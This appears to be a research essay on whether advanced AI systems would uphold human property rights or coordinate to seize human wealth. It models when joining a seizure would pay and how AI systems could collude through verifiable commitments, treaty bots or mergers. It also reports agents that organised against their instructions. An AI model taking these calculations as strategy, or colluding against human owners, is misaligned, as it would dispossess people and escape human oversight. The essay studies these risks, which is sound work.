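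In Hanson's example of short people killing the tall, the short hold back partly because blond people might be killed next. In the later post about retirees, Hanson explained why the danger would grow. Organising a seizure takes a lot of effort, so the victims must own enough to make it worthwhile. But a coalition that has done it once can do it again more easily, so it can target smaller groups.

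Suppose an AI system is considering building a data centre that costs 100 and will return 115 after one year. If it sees a 1 per cent chance that someone will seize the data centre before then, it expects about 114 and builds. If the seizure of human property leads it to raise that estimate to 15 per cent, it expects about 98 and doesn't build. It might also lend for shorter periods and demand payment in advance. If it spends money on weapons, its neighbours have a reason to arm as well. Assadi adds that even a system whose own property stayed safe would be worse off, because there would be less to buy once others stopped working and investing.

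### When would it pay to join in?

Joining a seizure pays if an AI system's share of the takings is worth more than three costs together. These are the cost of acting, the added chance of losing its own wealth later, and the trade it loses because other owners have become cautious. With everything measured as a fraction of the system's present wealth, it gains by joining when

*g* > *c* + *r* + *t*,

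where *g* is its share of the takings, *c* the cost of acting, *r* the added probability of losing everything later, and *t* the lost trade.

If all AI systems are equally rich and divide the takings equally, *g* depends only on the share of all wealth that humans hold. If that share is *h*, AI systems hold 1 − *h*, so *g* = *h*/(1 − *h*).

| Human share of all wealth | Gain to each AI system, relative to its own wealth |
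|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 11.1% |
| 25% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 100% |

If humans own 10 per cent of everything, a system gains from taking it only if the three costs add up to less than 11.1 per cent of the system's wealth. If fighting costs 2 per cent and lost trade 3 per cent, the system joins as long as the seizure raises its risk of later ruin by less than 6.1 percentage points. If humans own half of everything, the same system joins as long as the added risk is less than 95 points. If they own 1 per cent, fighting alone costs more than the system would gain.

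If humans own only a small share of wealth, AI systems are less tempted to take it, because they would gain less while each still risked all its own wealth. Their expected losses would also shrink a little, since a poorer group is easier to beat and robbing it might alarm fewer owners. But even small losses from reduced trade can add up. A system that loses 0.1 per cent of its wealth every year, and discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, has lost the equivalent of 2 per cent today.

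The human share would probably fall over time. If AI systems went from 1 per cent of all capital to half in about 22 years, the same growth rates would reduce the human share to 1 per cent after another 22. On these figures, the temptation to take human property is greatest early on, while people still own a large share of capital.

Assadi relies most on the case of Alaska, whose wealth the other 49 states could seize because they would easily win a civil war. He thinks they refrain mainly to preserve trust in property, though he allows that they also care about Alaskans. But Alaska's wealth is only about $1 trillion without federal property, while American households own roughly $170 trillion, so taking all of it would make everyone else about 0.6 per cent richer. Almost any harm from doing so would outweigh that gain. The case fits a future in which people own 1 per cent of the world's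 wealth much better than one in which they own half. Assadi himself treats it as a hypothetical and not as evidence.

The gains in the table are also the smallest possible, because they are calculated as if every AI system gets a share. If systems holding half of all AI wealth robbed humans and kept the proceeds, each would gain 22.2 per cent in the second row instead of 11.1.

A more serious problem is that the condition assumes that each system's choice decides whether the seizure happens. If the seizure will go ahead anyway, a system that stays out faces the same risk of being next and gets none of the land. Fear of the precedent then gives every system a reason to want the seizure stopped without giving any one of them a reason to stay out. That fear can deter an individual system only if a few refusals would stop the seizure, or if others would punish the participants, perhaps through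 the kind of boycott that Hadfield and Weingast describe.

### Would AI systems expect to be next?

In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Filan objects that AI systems could watch humans lose everything and still feel safe. Property rights are useful because they get productive agents to work and invest, and by 2100 humans would produce nothing. AI systems could therefore take property only from unproductive owners. They would also have a selfish reason to stop there, since robbing idle owners, unlike robbing workers, doesn't discourage work. An ordinary American can easily imagine being in an Alaskan's place, but a productive AI system has much less in common with a human living on rent.

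How much the seizure should worry an AI system depends on what it believed beforehand. Suppose a system gives a 90 per cent chance that other systems would never take anyone's property, 7 per cent that they would take it only from humans, and 3 per cent that they would take it from any weak owner. Once humans have lost their property, the first possibility is ruled out. The seizure was equally likely under the remaining two, so the odds between them stay at 7 to 3, and the chance that other systems would take property from any weak owner rises from 3 to 30 per cent. If the system is itself weak, that 27-point increase in risk easily outweighs a gain of 11.1 per cent.

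But if it had started with 9.9 per cent for "only humans" and 0.1 per cent for "any weak owner", its estimate would rise only from 0.1 to 1 per cent, and joining in would look attractive. Filan in effect objects that the second set of numbers is more realistic.

Evidence from foreign investment gives him some support. Wellhausen's *The Shield of Nationality* (2015) uses data from 1990 onwards to study how multinational companies respond when governments in the developing world break contracts. Companies tend to divert investment or leave when the victim shares their nationality, and otherwise seldom do anything that hurts the government much. Wellhausen writes that firms are likely to see a compatriot's broken contract as a warning that they may have problems too. Governments are also freer to favour one national group over another when their investors come from many countries. That casts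 some doubt on Assadi's expectation that a variety of AI systems will make people safer. But total expropriation is much more drastic than a broken contract, so it might alarm outsiders too.

Assadi adapts Martin Niemöller's poem about failing to speak out, imagining an AI system that reflects, "first they came for the humans". By his own account, Niemöller at first supported Hitler and became a dissident only when the regime went after Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his congregation. Like Wellhausen's companies, he took warning when the victims were close to him.

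Game theorists have also studied when a group that has robbed or excluded others would turn on its own members. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2008), in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, model a society where nobody can make binding political promises. A ruling coalition must be strong enough to beat its rivals. It must also contain no smaller group that could break away and rule without the others. The same economists had shown in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006) that under majority rule a coalition of three can meet this second requirement, but a coalition of two almost never can.

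Suppose whoever has more than half of the total power wins. Two AI systems have 10 and 9 units of power, and humans have 2. If the two systems rob the humans and leave them powerless, the stronger system has 10 of the remaining 19 units and can rob its partner. The weaker system should foresee this and defend the humans.

Now suppose there are three AI systems with power 5, 4 and 3, and humans have almost none. The three can rob the humans and safely stop, because none of them has a majority alone, and if two robbed the third, the weaker of the two would be next. In this model, fear of being next protects people only if they have enough power for a threatened AI system to need them as allies. That fear would do little to protect people who own a great deal but have no other source of power.

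### Productive systems will also become obsolete

Assadi answers Filan by imagining three kinds of AI system, A, B and C, in rising order of ability. The A systems do useful work and build up savings until later models outdo them at everything. The A systems then own property but produce nothing, as humans do. A rule that took property from idle owners would be bad for any system that expected to become one. Assadi also suggests, much more tentatively, that some AI systems might want to retire.

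The strength of this reply depends on how soon a system expects to become obsolete. If it discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, the certain loss of its present wealth in ten years is as bad as losing 39 per cent of it today, far more than the 11.1 per cent it could gain from humans. A loss 30 years away is only as bad as losing 6 per cent today. So rapid progress makes AI systems more careful about the precedent, provided they care about anything that far ahead.

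Some AI systems might never become obsolete, because engineers could keep upgrading them. Assadi asks why engineers couldn't upgrade people as well. Filan replies that developers can keep records of how they trained an AI system, look at all of its artificial neurons, and design it from the start to be easy to improve. Brains didn't evolve to be easy to improve, and a digital copy of a brain would have the same problem.

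An ageing AI system could also spend its savings on building a successor with the same goals, and so have little left to lose. But it would have to know how to make a new mind that kept those goals, which is the problem human developers face with AI. A system that couldn't solve this problem would be in much the same position as a human owner, and would have good reason to want idle owners to keep their property.

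Progress might also end. Filan suggests that AI systems could eventually get as much as is physically possible out of each atom, after which no successor could outperform the best of them. Assadi doubts that this would end obsolescence, because economies also change for social reasons. The systems that are best at making one year's fashionable rubber bracelets may not be best at making the next year's. Both regard the physical limit as very distant.

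Filan's more troubling example is that people eat pigs. If people spared the weak to set a good example for the strong, those who expect superhuman AI should be giving up meat. Filan's impression is that people who work on AI risk are more likely to be vegetarian than the general population, but that most of them still eat meat. Assadi replied that most people have never thought about how future AI might treat them, whereas AI systems will know from the start that better ones are coming. That explains why the general public eats meat, but not why AI researchers do, since they have thought about how future AI might treat them. Still, pigs have never held property under the same law as their owners, so eating one doesn't weaken any rule that protects a farmer's land.

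### Weaker systems might withhold their work

Assadi has a separate answer for AI systems too strong to fear anyone. In Filan's example on AXRP, the strongest systems make up 60 per cent of the workforce, weaker ones make up the rest, and humans do no work. If the strongest robbed the humans, the weaker systems might go on strike or refuse to work for the same wages.

Suppose the economy yields 100 a year. Humans receive 10 in rent and dividends, and the strongest systems pay the weaker ones 36 in wages and keep 54. Taking the humans' income gives the strongest systems another 10. But if the weaker systems then demand 28 per cent more pay to cover the risk of being robbed, the wage bill also rises by 10 and the gain disappears. If humans had been receiving only 1, with the other 99 split in the same proportions, a pay rise of about 2.5 per cent would have been enough to cancel the gain.

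Asking for higher pay is a more plausible response than striking. Strikes require coordination because a striker gives up its wages and may be replaced, but a nervous worker or lender can ask for better terms alone.

Filan points out that the strongest systems, unlike human conquerors, could destroy the weaker systems and run more copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi replies that computers are much easier to wreck than land, so systems that knew an attack was coming might blow up their own data centre and leave nothing to steal. Filan expects the owners of very valuable computers to protect them better. Neither claims to know which side would have the advantage.

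Assadi also argues that small, cheap models will probably always be the best choice for simple, repetitive jobs. If so, strong systems that destroyed the present ones would have to build more to replace them. But they could build replacements that worked without pay and owned nothing. These would have no savings to worry about and no reason to withhold their labour when humans lost their property. The reply works only while the weaker systems have property and are hard to replace.

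### What ruined the Russian economy?

Assadi's main historical evidence is the collapse under War Communism. *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922* (Harrison and Markevich 2012) estimates output by sector as a percentage of the 1913 level.

| | 1917 | 1918 | 1919 | 1920 | 1921 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale industry | 73 | 31 | 17 | 17 | 16 |
| Small-scale industry | 78 | 74 | 49 | 44 | 49 |
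| Agriculture | 80 | 61 | 53 | 50 | 45 |
| National income per head | 77 | 47 | 41 | 41 | 37 |

Assadi's figures hold up fairly well. He says industrial output fell by 80 per cent, and large-scale industry did shrink by 78 per cent between 1917 and 1921, though the fall was about two thirds with small workshops included. Farm output fell by 44 per cent, close to his 40 per cent for the grain harvest. His figure of two thirds for urban wages is harder to check. *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (Markevich and Harrison, 2011) reports that money wages fell to 4 per cent of their prewar value in real terms, but by then workers were living largely on barter and on public and private stocks.

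The timing suggests that expropriation caused much of the decline. Output per head fell by 39 per cent in 1918, but by only 14 per cent in 1919, when the fighting between the Red and White armies was fiercest. Large-scale industry, which the state nationalised in June 1918, suffered half of its total decline that year. The output of small workshops, most of which were still privately owned, hardly fell that year. But it fell by a third in 1919, before the state had extended public ownership to the smallest firms, and that looks more like an effect of the war.

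Farming allows a more direct comparison. Between 1917 and 1919, the area peasants sowed fell by a fifth in provinces with fighting and by 12 per cent in provinces without it. In one grain-growing region, rye yields fell by more than 30 per cent where armies fought and by more than 20 per cent where they didn't. So the declines in places without fighting were more than half as large as those in places with it.

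Expropriation can't explain all of that remainder. Prices were already rising by more than 15 per cent a month before the Bolsheviks took power. Germany then seized Ukraine, which had grown two fifths of the 1913 grain harvest, and factories lost military orders when Russia left the First World War. Bad weather made the famine of 1921 worse. The records for 1918, the most important year for this argument, are also the poorest of the period. Harrison and Markevich conclude that confiscation and rule by decree were probably the first cause of the disruption, though they note that there is no definitive study yet. They also stress that the economy failed to revive when the fighting stopped. Their reading seems fair, and Assadi still has a good case that expropriation can ruin an economy.

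That case still doesn't extend to owners who produce nothing. Harrison and Markevich mostly blame the economy's failure to revive on the requisition of grain, which left working peasants with no reason to grow more than they needed. In the factories, owners and their agents fled, and the officials who replaced them managed badly. The aristocracy's estates are closer to what human rentiers would own. Peasant communities took over most of that land and kept farming it. The government got no revenue or bread from the takeover, but this evidence doesn't show that the landlords' losses caused the collapse.

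Russia is better evidence that a seizure can spread. The Bolsheviks first targeted the land of the aristocracy and the church, and village communities often took the enclosed farms of independent peasants at the same time. The state nationalised the banks in January 1918, large industry in June, and by November 1920 even workshops with one or two workers. An artisan might have felt safe in 1917 because he worked for a living, but he could still lose his workshop. Officials at first accused only the richer peasants of hoarding grain, but later made whole villages and regions responsible for deliveries. However, the Bolsheviks objected to private ownership itself and were desperate for food and money, while AI systems that valued property among themselves might find it easier to stop.

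Japan's land reform after the Second World War is a closer parallel to taking property from people who live on rent. The government forced absentee landlords to sell their tenanted land for payments that inflation soon made almost worthless, and resold it to the tenants. Investment did not generally collapse, and the economy grew exceptionally fast in the following decades. The American occupation that had pushed the reform through then left, which gave other owners less reason to expect another round. AI systems that had robbed humans would still be there afterwards, just as able to do it again.

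## Other orders that AI systems could agree on

AI systems would have less reason to fear each other after taking everything from people if they had agreed beforehand where the taking would stop. An AI-only order would set that limit by protecting only what AI systems own. AI systems could also reserve rights for those that are very good at coordinating, or build a single system to enforce their agreements or even take their place. Assadi concedes that his argument works only if switching to an order like these would leave AI systems worse off.

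### Rights for AI systems only

AI systems could agree to respect property owned by AI systems but not property owned by people. Such an order would be easy to propose and understand because it is usually obvious whether an owner is a person or an AI system. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* expects AI systems to much prefer it to upholding human titles, which would require a "joint hallucination" that primates control almost everything on Earth. It adds that human law protects animals only as far as people's own values and tastes call for. *On Owning Galaxies* compares AI systems to countries, which benefit from international law because it often leaves them better off than war would. The post argues that AI systems might recognise each other's property for the same reason, but that people would not be parties to their agreements.

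The supplement also describes a hypothetical city whose laws let mice make all the big decisions by running across a board with the options written on it. The mice own most of the property, and people must use it for the mice's benefit. Nobody could predict when the revolution would come or what form of government would follow, but according to the supplement, it is safe to predict that the mice would end up with little or no power.

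Much of the absurdity comes from the idea of mice governing, but people who live on rent wouldn't have to govern anything. A baby can own an office block because trustees manage it and courts keep the trustees honest. The hotel owner Leona Helmsley, who died in 2007, even left $12 million in trust for her dog, though a judge cut the sum to $2 million. But the dog got the money only because people care about each other's wishes, which fits the supplement's view of animal protection. The case is reassuring only if some powerful AI systems care what happens to human owners, and the coordination argument has to work without that assumption.

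In a LessWrong discussion, one commenter argued that animals lose out because the law doesn't count them as owners, not because they are weak. Many people couldn't fight off a burglar either, but the police protect them because they are legal owners. Another commenter replied that nobody has a reason to bring animals into the property system, and that AI systems independent of people would have no reason to keep people in it. Unlike animals, human rentiers start inside the system, but how much this helps them depends on how hard it would be to remove them.

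### Why most dividing lines never produce a coalition

Assadi doubts that AI systems would unite against people just because the two groups are easy to tell apart. He argues that most natural ways of dividing the world never lead to war, and that most wars are not wars of extermination. In another LessWrong exchange, a commenter pointed out that white Germans fought white Englishmen while each side sought allies among much more distant peoples. In the First World War, for example, Germany fought alongside the Ottoman Empire and Britain alongside Japan. AI systems could also be bitter rivals. If one wants to turn all matter into paperclips and another wants to turn it all into pencils, they have no more in common than either has with people.

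Assadi also expects groups that mix people and AI systems to cut across the line between the two. An AI system that manages a human family's investments would lose a client if the family lost its property. But a tie like this makes a difference only if it is strong. Suppose AI systems manage all human assets for a yearly fee of 1 per cent. If they discount the future at 5 per cent a year, the fees are worth a fifth of the assets. If every system managed the same amount and got an equal share of the seized assets, each would gain five times what it lost. With equal shares, a system would lose overall only if it managed more than five times the average amount.

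Assadi warns that denying AI systems rights could make the line between AIs and humans important, because the AIs would then share a grievance. He cites the slave revolt in Haiti, after which the country's ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of the remaining French in 1804. Yet Dessalines spared Polish soldiers who had changed sides and some German settlers, so even that coalition did not simply follow skin colour.

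*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents treat people as outsiders. The researchers placed 64 agents in two arbitrary groups and asked them to divide points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 options, which ranged from favouring one recipient to favouring the other. When both groups were AI agents, the agents favoured their own group. When the researchers said that the other group was entirely human, the favouritism disappeared and the agents chose options near the middle.

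The first result supports Assadi's view, because it suggests that AI systems could easily split along lines that have nothing to do with people. The second suggests that current agents have learned to treat people fairly, though Wang and colleagues warn that this restraint can fail when an agent is unsure whether it is dealing with a human. The experiment is weaker evidence about a future property order, because the agents divided points they could not keep.

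### Secure property alongside slavery

The AI-only order may also be hard to reach. A LessWrong commenter accepted that an order that treated people like farm animals could be an equilibrium, but doubted that AI systems could get there in small steps. The commenter thought a new property system would more likely include as many owners as possible to win users, as Bitcoin does. Bitcoin's ledger records only which key controls which coins, so anyone who wanted to exclude human holders would first have to identify their keys.

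A second commenter replied with the example of American slavery. From the 1700s to the mid-1800s, white Americans had secure property and a strong rule of law among themselves while they enslaved black people. The commenter argued that a group can rig property rules in its own favour if it has enough force and a clear marker that lets its members act against outsiders without turning on each other. Skin colour was the marker in America, and the difference between a human and an AI system would be at least as clear.

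Virginia's history is evidence that exclusion can happen in small steps. In 1662 the colony made the children of enslaved women slaves from birth, and in 1670 it barred free black people from buying Christian servants. Anthony Johnson, a black man who arrived in bondage in 1621, had become free and acquired land under English law. When he died in 1670, a jury decided that the Crown could take land he had owned, on the ground that he was black and therefore an alien. In 1705 the colony ordered the seizure of all horses, cattle and hogs belonging to slaves. These steps did not make white planters fear that their own livestock would be seized.

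Marriage is an equally difficult case for the argument from mixed groups. Until the nineteenth century, English common law gave a husband his wife's money and movable goods and control of her land. Men and women shared homes and children, and many men must have cared about a daughter's or sister's wealth. Yet the rule lasted for centuries in a country with some of the most secure property rights in the world.

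These cases show that excluding a group can be stable, but they are weaker evidence about how AI systems would treat people who owned a large share of everything. Most enslaved people arrived in America with no property that American law recognised, so excluding them disrupted few existing loans and leases. Planters also needed enslaved people to work, so they had to keep paying for overseers and patrols. AI systems that took land from people who did no work would not have that continuing expense. American slavery ended only after white Americans had fought each other over it. AI systems might also come into conflict over human property, but human owners could wait a long time for that to happen.

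### Whose help does an order need?

Hadfield and Weingast's model, in which customers enforce the rules by boycotting wrongdoers, helps explain when an order can leave a group out. Suppose a seller has two buyers and would gain more by cheating one of them than he would lose if that buyer left. The victim can then deter him only if the other buyer would join the boycott.

The second buyer has no reason to join a boycott under rules that protect only the first, so both buyers will enforce the rules only if the rules protect them both. Hadfield and Weingast derive the generality of law from this need for help, without assuming that anyone likes fairness. But they also consider a third buyer whose help isn't needed. If the first two belong to an elite and the third is a peasant, the model allows the elite to treat conduct as wrong only when it harms one of them.

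Virginia's law of 1705 fits this pattern. It ordered churchwardens to sell the slaves' livestock for the benefit of the parish poor. White men of modest means served in the militia that helped control the slaves, so it made sense to give their class a stake in slavery.

Human owners resemble the peasant if AI systems can enforce the rules alone. In the earlier example, an AI system gains 5 by cheating and loses 1 for every customer who leaves, so deterring it takes six of its ten customers. If seven of them are AI systems, they can deter it without the three humans. But if two of the seven are locked into contracts, only five AI customers can join the boycott, and they need at least one human. Hadfield and Weingast likewise suggest that if nobody knows in advance which of three buyers the seller will need next, the rules have to protect them all.

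While people still run power stations, sit as judges and buy much of what AI systems sell, a new order that ignores them would lack help it needs. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) similarly lists universality among the features a legal order needs if it relies on ordinary people to punish wrongdoers. This dependence on people supports the commenter's prediction about an inclusive order better than the comparison with Bitcoin does.

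By 2100, however, rentiers might have only their spending to offer, and they would have money to spend only while others recognised their titles. If AI systems took the rents, they would replace the rentiers as the customers that businesses wanted to keep. The rentiers would lose the money that made a boycott a threat, so their spending would do little to discourage a joint seizure. It could still discourage a lone thief, who would lose the business of the humans whose titles still stood.

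### An order for skilled coordinators

AI systems might also choose whom to cooperate with by ability. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky argues that 20 superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with each other but not with humanity, because people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He also warns that having AI systems check each other's work would then stop protecting people, because a system could promise its checker a share of the gains from letting a harmful design through.

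An order of this kind could start with any two systems that could verify each other's promises and so make deals that nobody else could join. The group would grow from such pairs, without needing a list of members. This kind of order would therefore be easier to start than an AI-only order, which needs widespread agreement to stop recognising human titles.

Settling who had rights would be harder, though. Skill at coordinating comes in degrees, and many AI systems would be small, old or specialised. Systems below whatever line was drawn would have the same reason as people to oppose the order, and those just above it might expect to fall below it when better models arrived. Assadi thinks that differences in skill among AI systems would make this alternative harder to use. A technical test, such as whether a system can check a certain kind of proof, could supply a sharp line. But engineers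 would keep inventing better tests, and the strongest systems would be tempted to adopt each new one to shrink the group with rights.

Assadi adds that a man selling ice cream on a beach coordinates far less well than Amazon, with its lawyers and software, and is still safe from having his property taken. This shows that very unequal parties can live under the same property law, but not that the stronger party would uphold the law without being made to. The police who protect the ice-cream seller don't work for Amazon, whereas in the world MIRI describes, the most skilled parties are also the police.

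Katja Grace has argued that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't talk to them, since ants could do useful jobs such as cleaning pipes. AI systems can talk to people, so Assadi thinks this barrier won't apply between them. MIRI worries, though, that people could hear a promise from an AI system without being able to check it. People often decide whether to trust promises they can't check by looking at how someone has behaved before, and AI systems could do the same with people. Being unable to verify code would put people at a disadvantage but wouldn't necessarily exclude them.

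### Promises that a partner can check

AI agents can start organising without any special technology. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation organised among themselves, against their instructions. Keeping a large bargain over property would be harder because each party could gain by breaking it. Some researchers think AI systems could solve this without courts by letting each other inspect how they work.

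Game theorists study the extreme case, in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other's program before acting. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses the term "program equilibrium" for an equilibrium in the choice of programs. It uses a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Salib and Goldstein's sale without a contract. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing.

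Now suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both players get 3. A player who submits any other program gets at most 1, because the opposing program defects, so cooperation is an equilibrium. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this is fragile. If someone adds a comment to one program, the two no longer match and both players get 1. AI systems from rival companies would never match exactly.

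A better program searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two such programs cooperate with each other, as long as they can search through long enough proofs. This follows from Löb's theorem in logic. Roughly, if a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If it had a proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The theorem therefore guarantees that a proof exists, and both programs find it. A program that defects can't exploit a program of this kind, because no sound proof system can prove that the defecting program cooperates.

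Mathematicians can analyse these programs because they are only a few lines long, but the results can still be surprising. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) shows that some designs that seem bound to defect against each other end up cooperating, and describes the outcomes of even single games as poorly understood. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues settled one of the open cases in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) and verified their results with proof-checking software.

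Real AI systems would usually know much less about each other. They might question a partner without seeing how it works, or know only which company trained it. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for which program it faces. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency increased the amount of cooperation that could last in equilibrium. It also increased cooperation in simulations where more successful programs became more common.

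In a simple model, the more a system could gain by cheating, the more reliably its partner must be able to detect it. Suppose programs always recognise an honest partner and spot a cheat with probability *q*. An honest program gets 3. A cheat gets 1 if its partner spots it and 5 if not, so it can expect 5 − 4*q*. Honesty is the better choice if *q* is above 50 per cent. If a successful cheat could get 50 instead of 5, *q* would have to be above about 96 per cent. AI systems might therefore know enough about each other to trust promises about ordinary trades but not promises about how to divide the Earth.

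A program could also predict its partner's choice by running a copy of it. But the copy may try to run a copy of the first program, which runs another copy of its partner, and so on without end. Programs can avoid this by cooperating at once, without running anything, on a small share of occasions. If they do so 5 per cent of the time, the chain stops after about 20 steps on average. Simulation needs no proof, but each side must give the other a working copy of itself, and that copy must behave as the original would when the stakes were real.

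### What AI systems could still hide

Assadi doubts that inspection would make AI systems act as one. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, he says, and are more like brains than like software whose behaviour engineers can prove. Proving something about a five-line program is much easier than proving it about a system with a trillion adjustable numbers, especially one that keeps learning. Rival companies also have good commercial reasons not to show each other their models, although each company can inspect its own.

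The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* replies that AI systems could redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy. This might work, since a system that nobody trusts would lose valuable deals. But a rebuilt system has to keep its goals and abilities, and its partners have to make sure no older copy is still running elsewhere. So the proposal depends on much better methods of building minds and some way to account for the world's computers.

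Even rational parties can fail to agree when they have private information. Suppose two AI systems dispute assets worth 100, and a fight would destroy 20 of that, leaving 80 for the winner. The first system knows it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, so it expects 64 from fighting and won't accept less. The second thinks its chances are even, so it won't accept less than 40. Together they demand 104, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. The first system could reveal why it is so strong, but that might show its rival how to defend itself. Inspection therefore helps only if a system can prove its strength without revealing how to counter it.

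Assadi adds that bargains can fail because of a commitment problem, in which a party that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to today's bargain. He expects AI systems to overcome both obstacles better than people do, but not to remove them. He argues that if AI systems still have to judge each other by past behaviour, one that takes human property will damage its reputation. But even partial inspection might let a system that has just taken a human's property show that it respects the property of other AI systems.

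### Jointly built enforcers and mergers

AI systems that couldn't inspect each other might build a new AI together to enforce their agreement. Assadi calls this a treaty bot and finds it the most intriguing of the proposed technologies. All the parties could watch its construction from the start, so none would have to reveal its own workings to the others. The treaty bot could then hold the disputed assets or punish anyone who broke the agreement.

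Assadi warns that one party might hide a flaw in the enforcer that it could exploit later, and that less sophisticated parties might be unable to design or inspect the enforcer properly. People would be especially vulnerable to both problems. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* says people could not propose a trustworthy design of their own or tell which of the AI systems' designs would cheat them.

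Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes an ambitious version of such an enforcer. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI that enforces a short code, including respect for property. The AI would travel with the probe because, if settlers seized property in another galaxy, the news could take millions of years to reach anyone able to respond. It would have to stay stronger than everyone else in its colony and prevent any probe from leaving without a copy of it.

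Forethought would probably oppose its own plan without very strong guarantees that the enforcer would keep to the narrow code. A bad code could last for a very long time, and a fault shared by every enforcer could be disastrous everywhere at once. Varying the designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one enforcer fails. Suppose any design has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw. If 1,000 colonies all use the same design, there is a 1 per cent chance that every colony fails. If each colony uses a separate design, about ten will probably fail, and a single rogue colony might be enough to endanger the others.

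A reliable enforcer would protect whichever owners were specified in its code. If people and AI systems built one while people still had bargaining power, human titles would no longer depend on what AI systems expected of each other. If AI systems built it later among themselves, it could uphold an AI-only order just as firmly, and the fear of further seizures would no longer be an argument for human titles.

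AI systems might go further and merge or build a successor to replace them, as *If Anyone Builds It* suggests, to avoid losses from competing. They would have to agree on how much weight to give each system's goals, and every system would have a reason to exaggerate its strength to gain more weight. They would also have to trust the successor completely, since none of them would be left to correct it.

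If all the powerful systems merged into a single party, the coordination argument would no longer apply. A partial merger could also be dangerous for human owners. Five merged groups form only ten pairs, compared with about 500 billion for a million separate systems. The groups would still want rules about who owned what, but they could negotiate new ones much more easily.

### General rules and limited minds

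AI systems might also need general rules less than people do. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a University of Oxford lecture summary, argues that people value the rule of law partly because they can remember and process only so much information, are prone to bias and favouritism, and struggle to coordinate in large numbers. Advanced AI systems don't share these limits to the same degree, so they may have less reason to value the rule of law.

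General rules matter to human owners because they often apply regardless of who benefits. A rule that the registered owner keeps the land protects an idle person as much as a busy AI system. AI systems that could examine every case in detail might drop the rule and give each plot to whoever would use it best, which would rarely be a person who lives on rental income.

But better memory and faster thinking don't remove every reason for general rules. In Hadfield and Weingast's model, rules have to be general partly because traders know things about their own business that others can't easily find out. Suppose two AI systems each claim that they would make the best use of a power station. Both have a reason to exaggerate, and even a much faster judge may be unable to tell which is right. If the registered owner can sell the power station to the highest bidder, each system has to back its claim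 with its own money. AI systems would therefore have a good reason to keep ownership and sale, but they could do so while excluding people from the register of owners.

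## How a large change in capability could make a new order pay

AI systems could know for decades how they would divide up human property and still leave it alone, because they would lose more than they gained by taking it. That could change after a capability shift, which is a change in what some parties can do that is large enough to alter what they could gain by force or by coordinating without the others. Biologists who study why animals respect each other's territories have worked out how strong a challenger must be before it gains more than it loses by fighting, and political scientists who study war have worked out why the speed of the shift matters.

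### Why challengers give way to owners

*The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) models two animals competing for something that only one can have. Each can fight until one is hurt or gives up, or put on a display and retreat if the other attacks. A population can avoid most fights by following a rule that has nothing to do with strength, such as letting whoever arrived first win. *Asymmetric games* (Maynard Smith, 1982) calls one such rule "Bourgeois", under which the owner fights and the intruder retreats. As in Myerson's game, each side's choice makes sense given what it expects of the other.

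The simplest version assumes that owners and intruders are equally likely to win a fight. To drop that assumption, call the value of the prize *V*, the cost of losing a fight *C* and the challenger's chance of winning *p*. A challenger who attacks an owner who fights back can expect *pV* − (1 − *p*)*C*, and one who walks away gets nothing. Attacking therefore pays when

*p* > *C*/(*V* + *C*).

If the prize is worth 10 and losing a fight over it means a loss of 30, an AI system can expect to gain from fighting only when its chance of winning is above 75 per cent. With an even chance, it would expect to lose 10, so it leaves the owner alone. With a 95 per cent chance, it would expect to gain 8, so the owner's willingness to fight no longer deters it, and only a penalty of more than 8 from third parties would.

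| Challenger's chance of winning | Expected gain from attacking | Penalty needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −10 | None |
| 75% | 0 | None |
| 90% | 6 | More than 6 |
| 95% | 8 | More than 8 |
| 100% | 10 | More than 10 |

A challenger that is certain to win will still hold back if the penalty exceeds the value of the prize. If it sees only a 50 per cent chance that anyone will punish it, the penalty has to be twice as large. Very weak owners therefore depend on whether other strong parties will punish an attack. Suppose an AI system has ten trading partners, each worth 1 to it. Nine of them can deter it if it sees a 95 per cent chance that they would leave together. Suppose it then learns to make for itself half of what it used to buy from them. Losing all ten would now take away only 5, which is too little to deter it, so it attacks. So a change in capability can remove an owner's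 protection without making the attacker any better at fighting.

The 75 per cent threshold also overstates the owner's safety, because it assumes she is certain to fight. At that threshold, she can expect to lose 20 by fighting, so she would do better to hand the property over. She gains by fighting only if the challenger's chance of winning is below 25 per cent. Between 25 and 75 per cent, she is safe only if the challenger believes she would fight anyway. Police forces and armies make it more believable that property will be defended, because an officer answering a burglary call doesn't first calculate whether the house is worth the fight.

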